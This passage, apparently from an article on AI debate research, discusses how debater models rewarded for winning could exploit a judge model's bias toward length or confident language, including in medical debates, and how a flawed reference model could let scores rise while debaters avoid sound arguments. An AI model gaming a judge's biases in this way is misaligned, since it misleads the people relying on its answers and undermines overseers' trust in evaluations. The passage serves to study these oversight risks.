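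The warnings probably apply outside mathematics more than the gains do. A judge's bias toward length or confident language has little to do with mathematics, and a critic rewarded for winning would have the same reason to exploit it in a debate about medicine, where the experimenters might not notice. The DeepMind team hopes to extend its work to tasks without clear answers by treating a stronger model's answers as correct when measuring results. If that model also mistakes sound arguments for fallacies, the measured results could improve while the debaters learn to avoid those arguments.
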